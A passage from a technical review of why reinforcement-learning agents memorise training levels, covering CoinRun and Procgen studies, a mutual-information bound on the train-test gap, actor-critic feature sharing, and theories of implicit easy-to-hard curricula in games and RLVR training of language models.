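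LEEP's success supports the theory only loosely because, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge, its four policies are a crude approximation of all the sets of rules that fit the training levels. The theory also applies to agents that have not memorised anything. For example, a robot that has learned map-reading as a general skill, and reads 90% of new maps correctly, should still peek.

### Levels as fixed scripts

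In a generated level, the same sequence of actions always has the same result. *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) compares an agent that exploits this to a speedrunner, a player who finishes a familiar game as fast as possible. A speedrunner jumps at a run without checking the landing spot, because there was no saw there last time. Someone new to the level has to be more careful. The careful policy carries over to new levels, but it can score lower on the training levels.

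A simple example is a row of ten slot machines, one of which pays out on 60% of plays and the other nine on 20%. The best general policy is to stick to the good machine, which earns an average of 0.6 payouts per play. If the random seed is fixed, the same sequence of plays always gives the same payouts. At least one machine is due to pay on about 95% of plays, so a player who has memorised the payouts can earn about 0.95 per play, often from the bad machines. If the player chose at random among the machines due to pay, the memorised sequence earns only about 0.31 per play with a new seed. With many more bad machines, it would earn close to 0.2, about the same as always playing a bad machine.

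Memorisation helps less when there are more training seeds. With a single seed, the player can begin the memorised sequence at once. With a thousand, it first has to identify the seed, which takes at least ten plays because each play reveals only whether one machine paid. Until then, the good machine is usually the best choice.

An agent can identify a level much faster in a video game. In CoinRun, the background may be enough to identify it. Bertran and colleagues point out that the layout can also identify a level, for instance if it is the only one in the training set with two enemies before the first platform. A designer could remove the backgrounds, but the agent needs to see the layout to play. Similarly, an agent needs memory to keep track of things that have left the screen, but it can use the same memory to work out which level it is in.

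Bertran and colleagues looked for signs of speedrunning in CoinRun agents trained on 500 levels, where each coin is worth 10 points. Their plain agent averaged 9.74 on its training levels and 7.47 on new ones. An agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels averaged 9.14 on the same 500 levels and 9.05 on new ones. When this second agent succeeded, it took on average 4.65 frames longer than the plain agent on the training levels, but only 1.51 frames longer on new ones. Episodes last 45 to 50 frames. This pattern is consistent with the plain agent rushing through levels it recognises, but it is suggestive at best, because the difference between the agents had a spread across levels of more than 8 frames on the training levels and 12 on new ones.

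They also tried to discourage shortcuts. They split the 500 levels among ten policies and used the average of the ten to choose actions during training, so the agent would rarely use a trick that helped in only one group of levels. The test score rose from 7.47 to 8.23, while the training score fell from 9.74 to 9.54. The small drop in training score is consistent with some of the plain agent's points having come from memorised shortcuts.

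### A bound on the gap

If someone chooses a policy without looking at the training levels, its score on them will equal its score on all levels, apart from luck. A systematic gap arises because training fits the policy to those particular levels. Bertran and colleagues use this to derive a limit on the gap. In the notation of the gap formula, it is

|E[R(π, C<sub>train</sub>) − R(π, C<sub>all</sub>)]| ≤ √(2B² × MI / n)

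Here n is the number of training levels, C<sub>all</sub> contains every level the generator can make, and R is the expected discounted return. E is the average over random draws of the training set, with a new policy π trained on each. B is a constant large enough that every policy's expected return lies between −B/2 and B/2. MI is the mutual information between the training set and the trained policy, which measures how much someone could learn from the policy about which levels were in the set. It is zero if the choice of levels has no influence on the policy, and large if the policy contains a separate solution for each training level.

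Bertran and colleagues print the absolute-value bars inside the average instead of around it. That version can't be quite right, because it would rule out even chance differences between one set of levels and another when MI is zero. The form above matches the general theorem they apply.

If the mutual information (MI) between the policy and the training levels stays fixed, four times as many levels halve the limit on the gap. But if the policy stores a fixed amount of information about each level, MI grows in proportion to the number of levels, n, and the limit stays the same. Adding levels therefore lowers the limit only if the policy stores less information per level.

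The bound is also very loose. Returns in CoinRun lie between 0 and 10, so B is 20. To guarantee an average gap of at most one point with 500 training levels, the policy could carry no more than 0.9 bits of information about them. With 100,000 levels, it could carry 180 bits. A neural network's weights can store far more than that, so the bound can't predict a real agent's gap unless someone measures how much information about the levels the agent has stored.

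The formula leaves out much of what the researchers varied in the sweeps. The step budget, the network and the difficulty of the game affect it only through MI. It limits the gap between the training and test scores but not either score, so an agent that presses buttons at random satisfies it. It also can't explain why training return sometimes rises as levels are added.

### Tests with random rewards

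Researchers in supervised learning test directly for memorisation by giving the training images random labels and seeing whether the network can learn them. Random labels have no pattern, so a network that learns them must be memorising. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) adapted this test to reinforcement learning by randomising rewards.

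Zhang and colleagues divided the states of a simple control task into three zones. With a chosen probability, they multiplied the reward in a zone by a random number between −1 and 1. The multipliers were fixed for each training seed but differed between seeds, so an agent could learn them only by learning each seed separately. After training, they scored the agents on the original rewards.

In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, an agent trained on one seed learned the random rewards. The same kind of agent trained on 100 seeds couldn't memorise them all and learned the true reward instead. Its performance collapsed only when Zhang and colleagues randomised every zone, which left no true reward to learn. They saw the same contrast in Thrower, where a simulated arm throws a ball at a box. Cartpole is an imperfect test because a policy that keeps the pole up for longer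 can collect more reward even when the reward is random. An agent that memorises a positive random reward may therefore do well on the original task by accident.

Zhang and colleagues ran another version with handwritten digits, in which the agent starts in the middle of a covered image, uncovers it piece by piece and guesses the digit. They had to give the agent a larger network before it could score perfectly on 10,000 training images with random labels, and it failed on new images. In Cartpole, by contrast, a small network could not memorise 100 seeds. Whether an agent can memorise its training set therefore depends on its network as well as the number of levels.

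An agent that can memorise may still generalise when there is a real pattern to learn. With ordinary rewards, about 10 training seeds were enough for good generalisation in Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm, and 5 were enough in Thrower. But when Zhang and colleagues put five boxes in Thrower and told the agent which one to aim for, a train-test gap remained even with 100 seeds. In RandomMazes, Cobbe and colleagues still found a sizeable gap with 20,000 levels. The number of seeds or levels needed rises with the variety of the task. Zhang and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Chiyuan Zhang, Oriol Vinyals, Rémi Munos and Samy Bengio as evidence that agents tend to memorise their environments when the training tasks vary too little.

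In the version with five boxes, the agent trained on a single seed first learned a simple policy that slightly improved its test score. It started memorising its one training case only after that, and its test score dropped.

### Why predicting reward favours recognising the level

PPO trains an actor and a critic at the same time. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates the value of the current situation, meaning the discounted reward still to come. PPO uses this estimate to determine whether an action turned out better than expected. The actor and critic are often two outputs of the same neural network and share most of its layers.

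Recognising the level helps the critic more than the actor. Two CoinRun levels might show the same layout on the screen, with a pit just ahead. In one, the coin lies right after the pit, and in the other it is ten obstacles further on. The correct action is to jump in both cases, but the value is lower in the longer level because the reward comes later and the character may die on the way. The critic can predict this difference only if something else on the screen, perhaps the background, reveals which level it is. If the actor and critic share layers, the actor can use the same clue.

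In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) say they were the first to point out that sharing features in this way can lead to overfitting to spurious correlations. They gave the policy its own network and trained it with two extra objectives. One uses the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average, and the other discourages features that depend on the particular level. They also found that, among agents with shared networks, those with larger errors in their value predictions tended to generalise better. This makes sense if accurate predictions on a few levels come from memorising those levels.

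Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, used the Procgen games to estimate how much information a trained network's internal features carry about which training level the agent is in. When the actor and critic had separate networks instead of sharing one, the actor's features carried 20% less of this information and the critic's carried 35% more. Separating them also improved training and test scores. The extra parameters don't explain the improvement, since the separate networks still outperformed a shared network four times their size.

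These measurements support the argument about value prediction but show that it is only part of the explanation. An actor with no values to predict still carried about four-fifths as much level information as a shared network. Some of this information may be unavoidable. In an example from Garcin and colleagues, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and rejects the defective ones. If some levels have more defective parts than others, even a perfect agent's decisions carry some information about the level.

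A low reading doesn't rule out memorisation either. A network could memorise the right action for each training level and pass only that action, left or right, to its later layers. The features in those layers would contain very little information about which level the agent was in, and the agent would still fail on new levels.

Training the actor to predict value can sometimes help. Phasic Policy Gradient, a relative of PPO, does this deliberately in occasional rounds that use much larger batches of experience, and it generalises better than PPO. Garcin and colleagues found that the benefit appeared only when the batches were large and diverse. They conclude that such batches teach the actor facts about value that hold across levels. This suggests that the harm comes from predicting value on too narrow a range of experience.

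### Looking inside CoinRun agents

In 2020, researchers examined what CoinRun agents respond to. They split the critic's prediction into contributions from features in a middle layer of the network and traced each contribution to a place on the screen. In an agent trained on a constant supply of new levels, the features corresponded to objects in the game, such as saws, coins and enemies moving left. To check this, they removed the saw feature from the network. The share of levels that the agent lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed.

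An agent trained on only 100 levels was much harder to interpret. Its features responded to irrelevant objects in the background. The critic's prediction rose smoothly over the course of a level, which suggested to the researchers that the network had memorised the number of time steps left until the end. A memorised count predicts discounted reward well on a familiar level with a practised route, since each step brings the agent one step closer to the coin, but it is useless on a new level.

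The researchers then trained two agents on each of seven training-set sizes, from 100 to 100,000 levels. They tested each agent on 10,000 training levels and 10,000 new ones, drawn with repetition. Two of the researchers independently rated eight features of every network on whether each feature consistently tracked the same objects and whether its effect on the prediction made sense. The table shows average ratings, with the lowest and highest of the four ratings in brackets.

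| Training levels | Training levels completed (%) | New levels completed (%) | Features rated interpretable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.97 | 62.97 | 20 (4–53) |
| 300 | 99.84 | 67.30 | 13 (6–23) |
| 1,000 | 99.69 | 74.20 | 14 (10–21) |
| 3,000 | 99.56 | 90.12 | 35 (24–45) |
| 10,000 | 99.43 | 97.49 | 68 (54–90) |
| 30,000 | 99.53 | 98.78 | 85 (75–90) |
| 100,000 | 99.47 | 99.30 | 84 (70–96) |

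The training scores are above 99% throughout, so you can't tell from them that the agents play so differently. On new levels, completion rises from about 63% to over 99%. The interpretability ratings also rise, but mostly between 1,000 and 30,000 training levels. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, the agents complete another 11% of new levels, but their features become no easier to interpret.

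The ratings are much less reliable than the completion rates. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. Nobody told the raters how many levels a network had trained on, but they could partly guess it, because a smooth value curve is a sign of a small training set. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which could have exaggerated it. The researchers describe the results as mainly illustrative.

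"Understanding RL Vision" proposed the diversity hypothesis, which is that a network will usually develop features that people can understand if, and only if, its training is varied enough. The condition applies separately to each level of abstraction. The "only if" part follows from the argument about memorisation. If a network can succeed by relying on the peculiarities of a few game levels, training doesn't push it to develop features general enough for a person to recognise. The "if" part is weaker, and the researchers expect it to hold often, but not always. A feature must also be useful for the task, so varying something irrelevant wouldn't be enough.

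"Level of abstraction" means the kind of thing that varies. CoinRun's generator rearranges objects, and the researchers found interpretable features mainly in the layer that locates objects. The game has only a few visual patterns, and the earlier layers seemed mostly to have memorised combinations of colours. Its rules are also few and simple, and the later layers contained mixtures that were hard to interpret.

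This fits the hypothesis, which the researchers called "highly unproven", but the pattern comes from one game and they noticed it before they stated the hypothesis. They also tried to increase the visual variety with generated character images and added noise, but this made no noticeable difference to another interpretability technique that had failed on CoinRun. They suggested that diversity may have to be judged by what the task requires, since an agent can solve CoinRun with simple visual shortcuts however varied the pictures are.

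### Predicting test scores from a network's weights

If memorisation leaves traces inside an agent's network, it might be possible to predict how the agent will do on new levels without running it on any. In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of PPO agents, measured each agent's average reward on unseen levels, and trained a separate network to predict that reward from the agent's weights.

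The experiments used two games. In a MiniGrid task where the agent crosses rooms through gaps in the walls, each agent trained on a single level. In CoinRun, each agent trained on 20 levels. One predictor took the raw weights as input, arranged like the pixels of an image. The other took summary statistics for each layer, such as the variance and the largest and smallest weights. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual rewards, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

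| Input to the predictor | MiniGrid | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.941 | 0.423 |
| Summary statistics | 0.885 | 0.568 |

The predictions are very good in MiniGrid, but in CoinRun even the better predictor accounts for only about a third of the variation between agents (0.568 squared is 0.32). Moulin and colleagues then added the summary-statistics predictor to PPO's training objective, so that training also adjusted the agent's weights to raise its predicted score. This gave higher rewards on unseen levels in both games, averaged over 30 agents.

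It is doubtful how much of this is due to memorisation. The predictor estimates the reward on new levels, not the train-test gap, so its estimates may reflect how much an agent has learned in general. This is a particular concern in CoinRun, where each agent trained for only 150,000 steps, compared with 256 million in the main CoinRun sweep. Some of these agents may have done badly on new levels because they had barely learned to play. To separate the two explanations, one would need to predict the gap among agents with similar training scores.

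### The best possible training score

If memorisation alone determined training scores, agents with the smallest training sets would have the highest scores. Suppose 200 levels are split at random into two halves. The policy with the highest average score on all 200 has the same average over the two halves. But for each half, there may be another policy that does better, because it doesn't have to work on the other half. So the best achievable score on 100 levels is, on average, at least as high as the best achievable score on 200. The same argument works for any larger set.

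CoinRun follows this pattern, since the completion rate on training levels was highest for the agent trained on 100 levels. CoinRun-Platforms doesn't, because the agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels did better on unfamiliar levels than the 100-level agent did on its own training set. The unlimited-supply agent's policy would have done about as well on a typical set of 100 levels, so a better policy existed for the 100-level agent, but its training didn't find it. Memorisation explains the 100-level agent's poor score on new levels, but its shortfall on its own levels must come from how it learned, such as what it tried early in training or how long it trained.

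## How random sampling could produce an easy-to-hard order

If the 100-level agent in CoinRun-Platforms fell short on its own levels because of how it learned, an implicit curriculum might explain the shortfall. In such a curriculum, levels differ in difficulty, and the agent first earns reward on the easy ones. Some of what it learns there, such as how to time a jump, also works on harder levels, so it can then learn from those too.

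In RandomMazes, for example, the mazes range from 3 to 25 cells a side, and every size is equally likely. An agent wandering at random will soon reach the goal in a tiny maze, but it will rarely find it in a large one before time runs out.

For an implicit curriculum to explain a higher training score, agents must learn easy levels first, and doing so must help them learn the hard ones. *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) uses "implicit curriculum" to mean only the order in which a network learns examples. In its experiments on image classification, networks of the same type learned randomly sampled images in much the same order, but this doesn't mean that learning the early images made the later ones easier to learn.

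### A model with one shared skill

Purely as an illustration, suppose a level requires L correct decisions in a row, and the agent gets each one right with probability p, which is the same on every level. It then completes the level with probability p<sup>L</sup>. Because training changes the agent in small steps, the relevant quantity is the slope of p<sup>L</sup>, L × p<sup>L−1</sup>, which measures how much the success rate rises when p rises slightly.

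| Chance of a correct decision (p) | Slope, 1 decision | Slope, 4 decisions | Slope, 10 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.9 | 3.9 |

At p = 0.5, the agent completes the ten-decision level about once in a thousand attempts, and a small improvement in p barely changes that. Nearly all of the learning signal comes from the two shorter levels. At p = 0.7, a small improvement in p raises the success rate most on the four-decision level, and at p = 0.9 it does so on the ten-decision level. The signal moves from easier to harder levels as p rises, although the agent still plays each level equally often.

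The easy levels also save time. Suppose p rises at a rate equal to the average slope of the levels the agent practises. Starting from p = 0.5, an agent that practises all three levels reaches a 50% success rate on the ten-decision level about seven times sooner than an agent that practises only that level. The first agent spends only a third of its practice on the hard level, but the easy levels raise p early on, when the hard level barely raises it.

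### When levels don't share a skill

The benefit disappears if each level has its own p, as happens when the agent memorises, because learning when to jump on one level then doesn't help on another. Practice on the short levels leaves the ten-decision level at p = 0.5, with a slope of 0.02, and that level still gets only a third of the episodes. Reaching 50% success on it takes about 21 times as long as with a shared p.

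The agent still learns the levels from easy to hard, because the shorter ones need fewer correct decisions and give a stronger signal at the start. So observing this order would not show that the easy levels helped the agent learn the hard ones. To show that, a researcher would have to remove the easy levels and see whether the hard ones take longer to learn.

When an agent learns one thing before another, this can even be a sign that learning the first is holding back the second. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) analysed an agent that has to learn a different action for each of two situations. The two situations share a parameter that makes one action more likely in both, so getting better at one situation tends to make the agent worse at the other. The agent learns from its own successes, so it also learns less from the situation it is worse at. It often masters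 one situation, stalls for a long time and only then learns the other, even when learning both together would have been faster. With eight competing situations, the agents stalled more times, and each stall was exponentially longer than the one before.

These plateaus disappeared when Schaul and colleagues told the agent the correct action instead of leaving it to find the reward, even though the two situations still competed for the shared parameter. This difference between reinforcement learning and supervised learning may partly explain why more data affects their training scores differently. But more levels won't necessarily help, because new levels that conflict with the old ones could make the plateaus worse.

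### Why 100 levels might not be enough

The main problem for the curriculum explanation is that a random set of 100 levels already contains easy and hard ones. In the model with a shared p, the number of levels makes no difference. If a third of the levels need one decision, a third need four and a third need ten, p follows the same path with 99 levels as with 99,000. Differences in difficulty can explain why an order emerges, but not why a larger set raises the training score. There are at least four possible explanations for the higher score.

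#### Less memorisation

A real network probably falls between the two versions of the model, with some behaviour that works on every level and some that works only on particular levels. Practice on any level can improve the shared behaviour, but level-specific behaviour can improve only through practice on that level. If the number of training steps is fixed, a larger training set leaves much less time to memorise any one level.

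Memorisation would raise the training score in the short run. But if the agent solves its easy levels from memory, those levels do little to improve the skills it needs on the hard ones, which could lower the score later. Cobbe and colleagues made a similar suggestion about skills that carry over between training levels. The idea also fits the finding that separating the actor from the critic left the actor with less information about the level and raised the training score.

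The training score often doesn't rise as the gap narrows, though it should if memorisation were the whole explanation. In RandomMazes, the score rose while the gap stayed wide, and in CoinRun-Platforms it rose after the gap had nearly closed. The agent might have memorised levels early in training and lost time before it learned to generalise, but a gap measured at the end of training can't show whether this happened.

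#### A denser range of difficulty

A small training set might lack levels of intermediate difficulty. The agent would then learn the easy levels but have no slightly harder ones that it could solve next. A larger set would probably include these intermediate levels.

This is more plausible when difficulty has several dimensions. For example, if the 81 difficulty groups in the explicit curriculum for Leaper were equally common, a random set of 100 levels would miss about 23 of them, but a set of 1,000 would almost certainly include them all. This could explain an improvement between 100 and 1,000 levels, but only a much smaller one between 10,000 and 100,000.

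The maze results are hard to explain this way. A set of 4,000 mazes has, on average, more than 170 of each size, yet doubling the set still raised the training score. Size may not be the only thing that makes a maze hard, and a larger set could contain some rare but useful kind of maze. But if only one maze in 10,000 is of that kind, a small set will usually have none, and under uniform sampling from a large set the agent will see one in only about one episode in 10,000, too rarely to get much practice.

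#### Easier exploration

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on one hard level in each of eight Procgen games, choosing levels where a random agent would almost never find a reward. After 200 million steps of PPO, the average return was zero in all eight. An agent that makes progress on a varied set of levels can therefore fail to learn on a single hard one. But these levels were not chosen at random, so the test doesn't show whether 100 random levels are too few.

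*Sample Efficient Myopic Exploration Through Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains how other tasks can make exploration easier. In the paper's example, an agent starts at one end of a hallway and has to find a goal at the other end. If the goal is 20 steps away, an agent that chooses at random between forward and back has about one chance in a million of walking straight to it.

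Suppose there are 20 tasks, with a goal at every distance from 1 to 20. To reach the goal at step 20, an agent that can already reach step 19 only has to follow that policy and then take one exploratory step. With the exploration rates that Xu and colleagues choose, the chance of this is 1 in 420. Their algorithm picks one of the 20 tasks' policies at random for each episode, which lowers the chance to 1 in 8,400. That is still far better than one in a million. Each solved task makes the next one reachable, so the agent reaches goals farther and farther down the hallway without anyone putting the tasks in order.

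The hallway example works only if the goals are at many distances, since twenty tasks with the same distant goal would be no easier than one. In this form, the exploration account therefore has the same problem as the account based on a denser range, because 100 random levels already cover much of the range. Their algorithm also keeps a separate policy for each task and tries it on the others, whereas PPO trains one network, which can carry a skill from one task to another only if it generalises.

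Variety might also help exploration because, as *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, what an agent learns about part of one environment can be useful in another even if it has no use in the first. For example, an agent that wanders into a side passage may find nothing there but learn how to climb out of one. The paper's exploration method did significantly better on Procgen than simpler methods. This shows that exploration matters in these games, but not that it is why larger training sets help.

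#### Less early stagnation

An agent trained on few levels may settle early into habits that work on some of them and then find it hard to change. This could happen through the interference that Schaul and colleagues describe, or through plasticity loss, in which a network becomes less able to learn as training goes on. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested for plasticity loss in CoinRun by changing the training conditions between rounds. Agents that kept their old weights did worse than agents whose networks started afresh. Earlier training can therefore make it harder for CoinRun agents to learn, but the comparison doesn't show that small training sets make this more likely.

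*Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer example of variety speeding up training, in supervised learning. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to infer an unknown function from examples and predict its next output. When the model trained on a single type of function, its error typically stayed flat for thousands of steps before dropping suddenly. Training on several types at once shortened the flat period.

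| Type of function | Steps to leave the plateau, trained alone | Steps, trained with five other types |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky-ReLU regression | 9,700 | 1,900 |
| Quadratic regression | 17,100 | 2,400 |
| Linear regression | 35,600 | 1,900 |
| Sparse parity, 2 inputs | Over 1,000,000 | 2,300 |

In the mixed runs, Kim and colleagues kept the total number of examples per step the same, so each type got only a sixth of them. The model still learned even leaky-ReLU regression, the quickest type to learn alone, about five times faster. It had no easier type to build on, so an easy-to-hard curriculum can't fully explain the result. Less memorisation and easier exploration can't explain it either, because the model saw newly generated examples throughout and didn't have to search for rewards.

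Kim and colleagues attribute the speed-up to structure the types share, which the model learns faster from a varied mix. They found an exception, a task based on random automata that sped up learning of the other tasks but was not itself learned faster. It is unclear how much of this applies to games, because the experiment added new types of function, while the game sweeps add more levels from the same generator.

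#### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations can all be partly right. An agent that memorises less may also explore better, for instance. But each suggests a different way to raise the training score on a small set without adding levels at random.

| Explanation | What should help with the same number of levels |
|---|---|
| Less memorisation | Making it harder for the network to recognise individual levels |
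| Denser range of difficulty | Replacing some levels with hand-picked ones of the missing difficulties |
| Easier exploration | Rewarding the agent for trying unfamiliar things |
| Less early stagnation | Resetting part of the network, or otherwise keeping it able to learn |

A longer run would help too, since it would show whether agents with small training sets are stuck or merely slow.

### A theory of the relay from easy to hard

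The most detailed theory of an implicit curriculum comes from research on language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes responses that reach correct answers more likely. The model often gets no reward for a solution that goes wrong at the last step, much as a CoinRun agent gets none if it dies just before reaching the coin.

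*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem in which the model has to apply a list of L operations, in the right order, to a starting state, a bit like following a ball through a series of shuffles. The model earns a reward of 1 if its final state is correct and 0 otherwise. Only the length of the list affects difficulty, and longer lists are harder.

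The theory relies on several simplifying assumptions. The model is a small transformer that can already carry out any single operation almost perfectly. That part stays fixed, so training only has to teach the model which operation to look at next. Because the problem is symmetric, progress depends almost entirely on one number, how strongly the model prefers the correct operation. Wrong sequences of operations almost never lead to the right answer. The theory also uses the exact average learning signal instead of estimating it from a limited number of attempts.

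Under these assumptions, the learning signal from problems of length L is proportional to

Δ<sup>L</sup> × (1 − Δ)

where Δ is roughly the chance of getting a single step right. More exactly, it is the probability of the correct next state minus that of an unrelated one. The term Δ<sup>L</sup> makes the signal tiny when the problem is too hard, and 1 − Δ makes it fade once the model has almost mastered the problem. The illustrative model gives the same formula if p is a logistic function of a network weight and one divides the signal by L, as Huang and colleagues do.

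In the illustrative model, p is the same on all levels, but here Δ is lower for longer problems because the model has more operations to choose from. The same strength of preference for the correct operation therefore gives a lower chance of success at each step.

#### Smooth ranges and breaks

If all the problems are too long, training barely starts, because the learning signal is exponentially small in the problem length L. With a mix of lengths, the short problems strengthen the preference for the correct operation, which eventually makes the longer ones learnable. Whether training progresses smoothly from short problems to long ones depends on the ratio between one length and the next.

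Suppose the levels in the illustrative model need either 1 or 100 decisions. At p = 0.9, the agent completes the long level about 3 times in 100,000 attempts. It needs p = 0.99 to succeed about 37% of the time, but by then it fails the short level only 1% of the time and has little left to learn from it. Progress therefore slows just when the agent needs the last few improvements. A level with 10 decisions would help, since at p = 0.9 the agent completes it about 35% of the time and still has plenty to learn from it.

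Huang and colleagues call the smooth case the relay regime. In this regime, the next length starts to give a useful signal before the signal from the current one fades, so progress continues without a long break. This happens when the ratio between neighbouring lengths stays below some constant as the number of possible states, d, grows.

If the ratio grows with d, progress plateaus for a long time after the model masters each length. The shorter problems continue to strengthen the preference for the correct operation, but very slowly and with no visible effect on the next length. Eventually the next length becomes learnable and its score rises quickly.

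The theory gives the length of these waits, measured from 99% success on one length to 1% success on the next. Ignoring some logarithms and a factor common to both cases, the wait at a wide break is about d<sup>C−1</sup> training updates, where C is a constant set by the fixed part of the model. With a constant ratio R, the wait is at most d<sup>C(1−C/(C+R))−1</sup>. If C were 10, the exponent would be 9 for a wide break, at most 4 for a ratio of 10 and at most 0.67 for a ratio of 2. These formulas describe what happens as d becomes very large, so they don't show at what ratio a real model would start to stall.

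A smooth range also needs few lengths. If each length is twice the one before, nine are enough to get from 4 to 1,024. A random set of 1,000 levels would normally contain a range like this, so the theory gives no obvious reason why 100,000 levels should work better.

#### Tests of the theory

In a small experiment close to the theory, Huang and colleagues trained one model on lengths 5, 15 and 45 and another on 5 and 35. The first model progressed fairly quickly from each length to the next. The second model's success on length 35 stayed near zero throughout, although 35 is shorter than 45.

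They also trained two language models to multiply whole numbers, with longer numbers as the harder problems. The smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, made no progress in 1,000 updates when trained only on five-digit numbers, but exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 updates when trained on three or four digits. They then compared mixes with small and large jumps in length. For the smaller model, one mix had every length from three to nine digits and the other had only three, six and nine. With small jumps, accuracy rose on one length after another, from easy to hard, but with large jumps, accuracy on nine-digit numbers stayed at zero.

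These results support the idea that intermediate problems help. They don't confirm that the plateaus end, because the hardest problems in the large-jump mixes were still unsolved when training stopped. The comparison is also harder to interpret for the larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, because its large-jump mix had harder problems as well as larger jumps. That mix went up to 18 digits, while the small-jump mix went up to 10.

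#### When two difficulties are enough

Training examples don't always need to cover a smooth range of difficulty. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) analyse a task in which a model starts somewhere on a chain of linked points and has to find its end. The task is easy when the model starts near the end. They prove that a simple transformer can learn the task in a reasonable time from a mix of very easy and very hard examples, with nothing in between. Without easy examples, it barely changes, even if training time grows exponentially with the chain's length.

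The difference probably comes from how much the easy and hard problems have in common. In the chain task, the model sees the whole chain in every problem, and only the starting point changes. The chance of a correct step is therefore the same for easy and hard problems, as in the illustrative model. In the task Huang and colleagues studied, each step is also harder in longer problems, so a skill learned on short problems carries over less fully.

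Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on arithmetic problems with 15 grades of difficulty and tested it on the hardest grade. Training only on that grade gave 52.9% accuracy, and an even mix of all 15 gave 96.2%. A mix of the ten easiest gave 91.6%, even though it included no problems from the tested grade. In another experiment, they kept the number of grades, the share of the hardest problems and the amount of training constant. Including easy problems still helped substantially, so the benefit didn't come only from more variety.

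### How far the theory applies to games

The theory fits mazes and the original CoinRun best, because the agent gets its reward only at the end of a level. It fits CoinRun-Platforms less well, because each coin earns points and an agent can learn from a hard level long before it can finish it. This is awkward for the theory, since CoinRun-Platforms has one of the clearest increases in training return.

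Game agents also start with far fewer skills than the model in the theory, which can already perform each step and only has to learn which one comes next. A PPO agent starts with a random network and has to learn to recognise saws, time its jumps and plan a route all at once. Hard levels may need skills that never come up on easy ones, in which case practice on easy levels won't make the hard ones learnable. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation, that hard reasoning problems may require rarer skills and not just more steps.

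The theory also uses the exact average signal, which makes hard levels look more useful than they would be in practice. An agent that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts has a positive average signal, but it will usually go thousands of episodes without a success to learn from. Breaks in the range of difficulty could therefore matter more for a real agent than the theory suggests.

The theory also leaves out memorisation. Its training problems come from an unlimited supply and the model has no separate parameters for each problem, so there is no train-test gap.

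## Experiments that record or change the mix of levels

To test whether an agent learns levels in order of difficulty, researchers need to know how hard each level is. They can't get this from the original Procgen, because its generator turns a seed into a level without exposing the settings used. In *Implicit Curriculum in Procgen Made Explicit*, Tan, Wang and Wang (2024) rewrote the code as C-Procgen, which exposes more than 100 of these settings. C-Procgen keeps the games' rules and the easy-mode mix of levels, but lets researchers see and choose the context of each episode, such as the size of a maze or the number of enemies.

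### Watching the order of learning

Tan and colleagues trained PPO agents on nine Procgen games, with five runs of 25 million steps for each game. They sampled uniformly from all the levels the generator can make, so any order had to come from the agent's own learning. For each context, they recorded the average score, the number of steps the agent spent in it and the loss per sample.

The loss that PPO tries to reduce combines three terms, one for the policy, one for the error in the critic's value predictions and one that encourages varied behaviour. A sample is one step of play, so the loss per sample roughly measures how strongly each step in a context pushes the network to change.

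The clearest example is Ninja, a platform game in which the agent jumps between ledges and avoids bombs. Its six contexts differ in the number of sections, the width of the gaps and the chance of bombs. The easiest has one section with the smallest gaps and no bombs, while the hardest has five sections, wider gaps and a bomb probability of 0.5.

Tan and colleagues compared five points in training. The agent scored well in the easiest context by the second point, but not in the hardest until the fifth. The loss per sample also shifted from easy contexts to hard ones, and at each point it was highest in contexts of intermediate difficulty. Tan and colleagues' explanation is that the critic can predict the outcome when the agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, so the loss is small, but is often wrong when the agent succeeds only sometimes.

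A high loss doesn't prove that the agent is learning, because an agent stuck at a 50% success rate would also have unpredictable results, and its loss could stay high indefinitely. The scores are stronger evidence of learning, and they rose in the same order as the loss moved. Tan and colleagues saw similar patterns in the other games.

So agents do learn easy contexts first under uniform sampling. But this order can appear even when nothing learned on an easy level helps on a hard one, as in the illustrative model.

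### Where the practice goes

Each context was equally likely at the start of an episode, but episodes vary in length, so the agent didn't spend equal time in each. For most of training in Ninja, the majority of steps came from hard contexts. Early in training, those steps produced little loss because the agent failed in much the same way every time.

To measure this mismatch, Tan and colleagues define loss production efficiency. For training iteration i, it is

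E<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>c</sub> (p<sub>c,i</sub> × l<sub>c,i</sub>) / max<sub>c</sub> l<sub>c,i</sub>

Here p<sub>c,i</sub> is the share of steps that the agent spends in context c, and l<sub>c,i</sub> is the loss per sample there. The fraction divides the agent's average loss per step by the average it would get if every step came from the context with the highest loss. The efficiency of a run is the average over all iterations.

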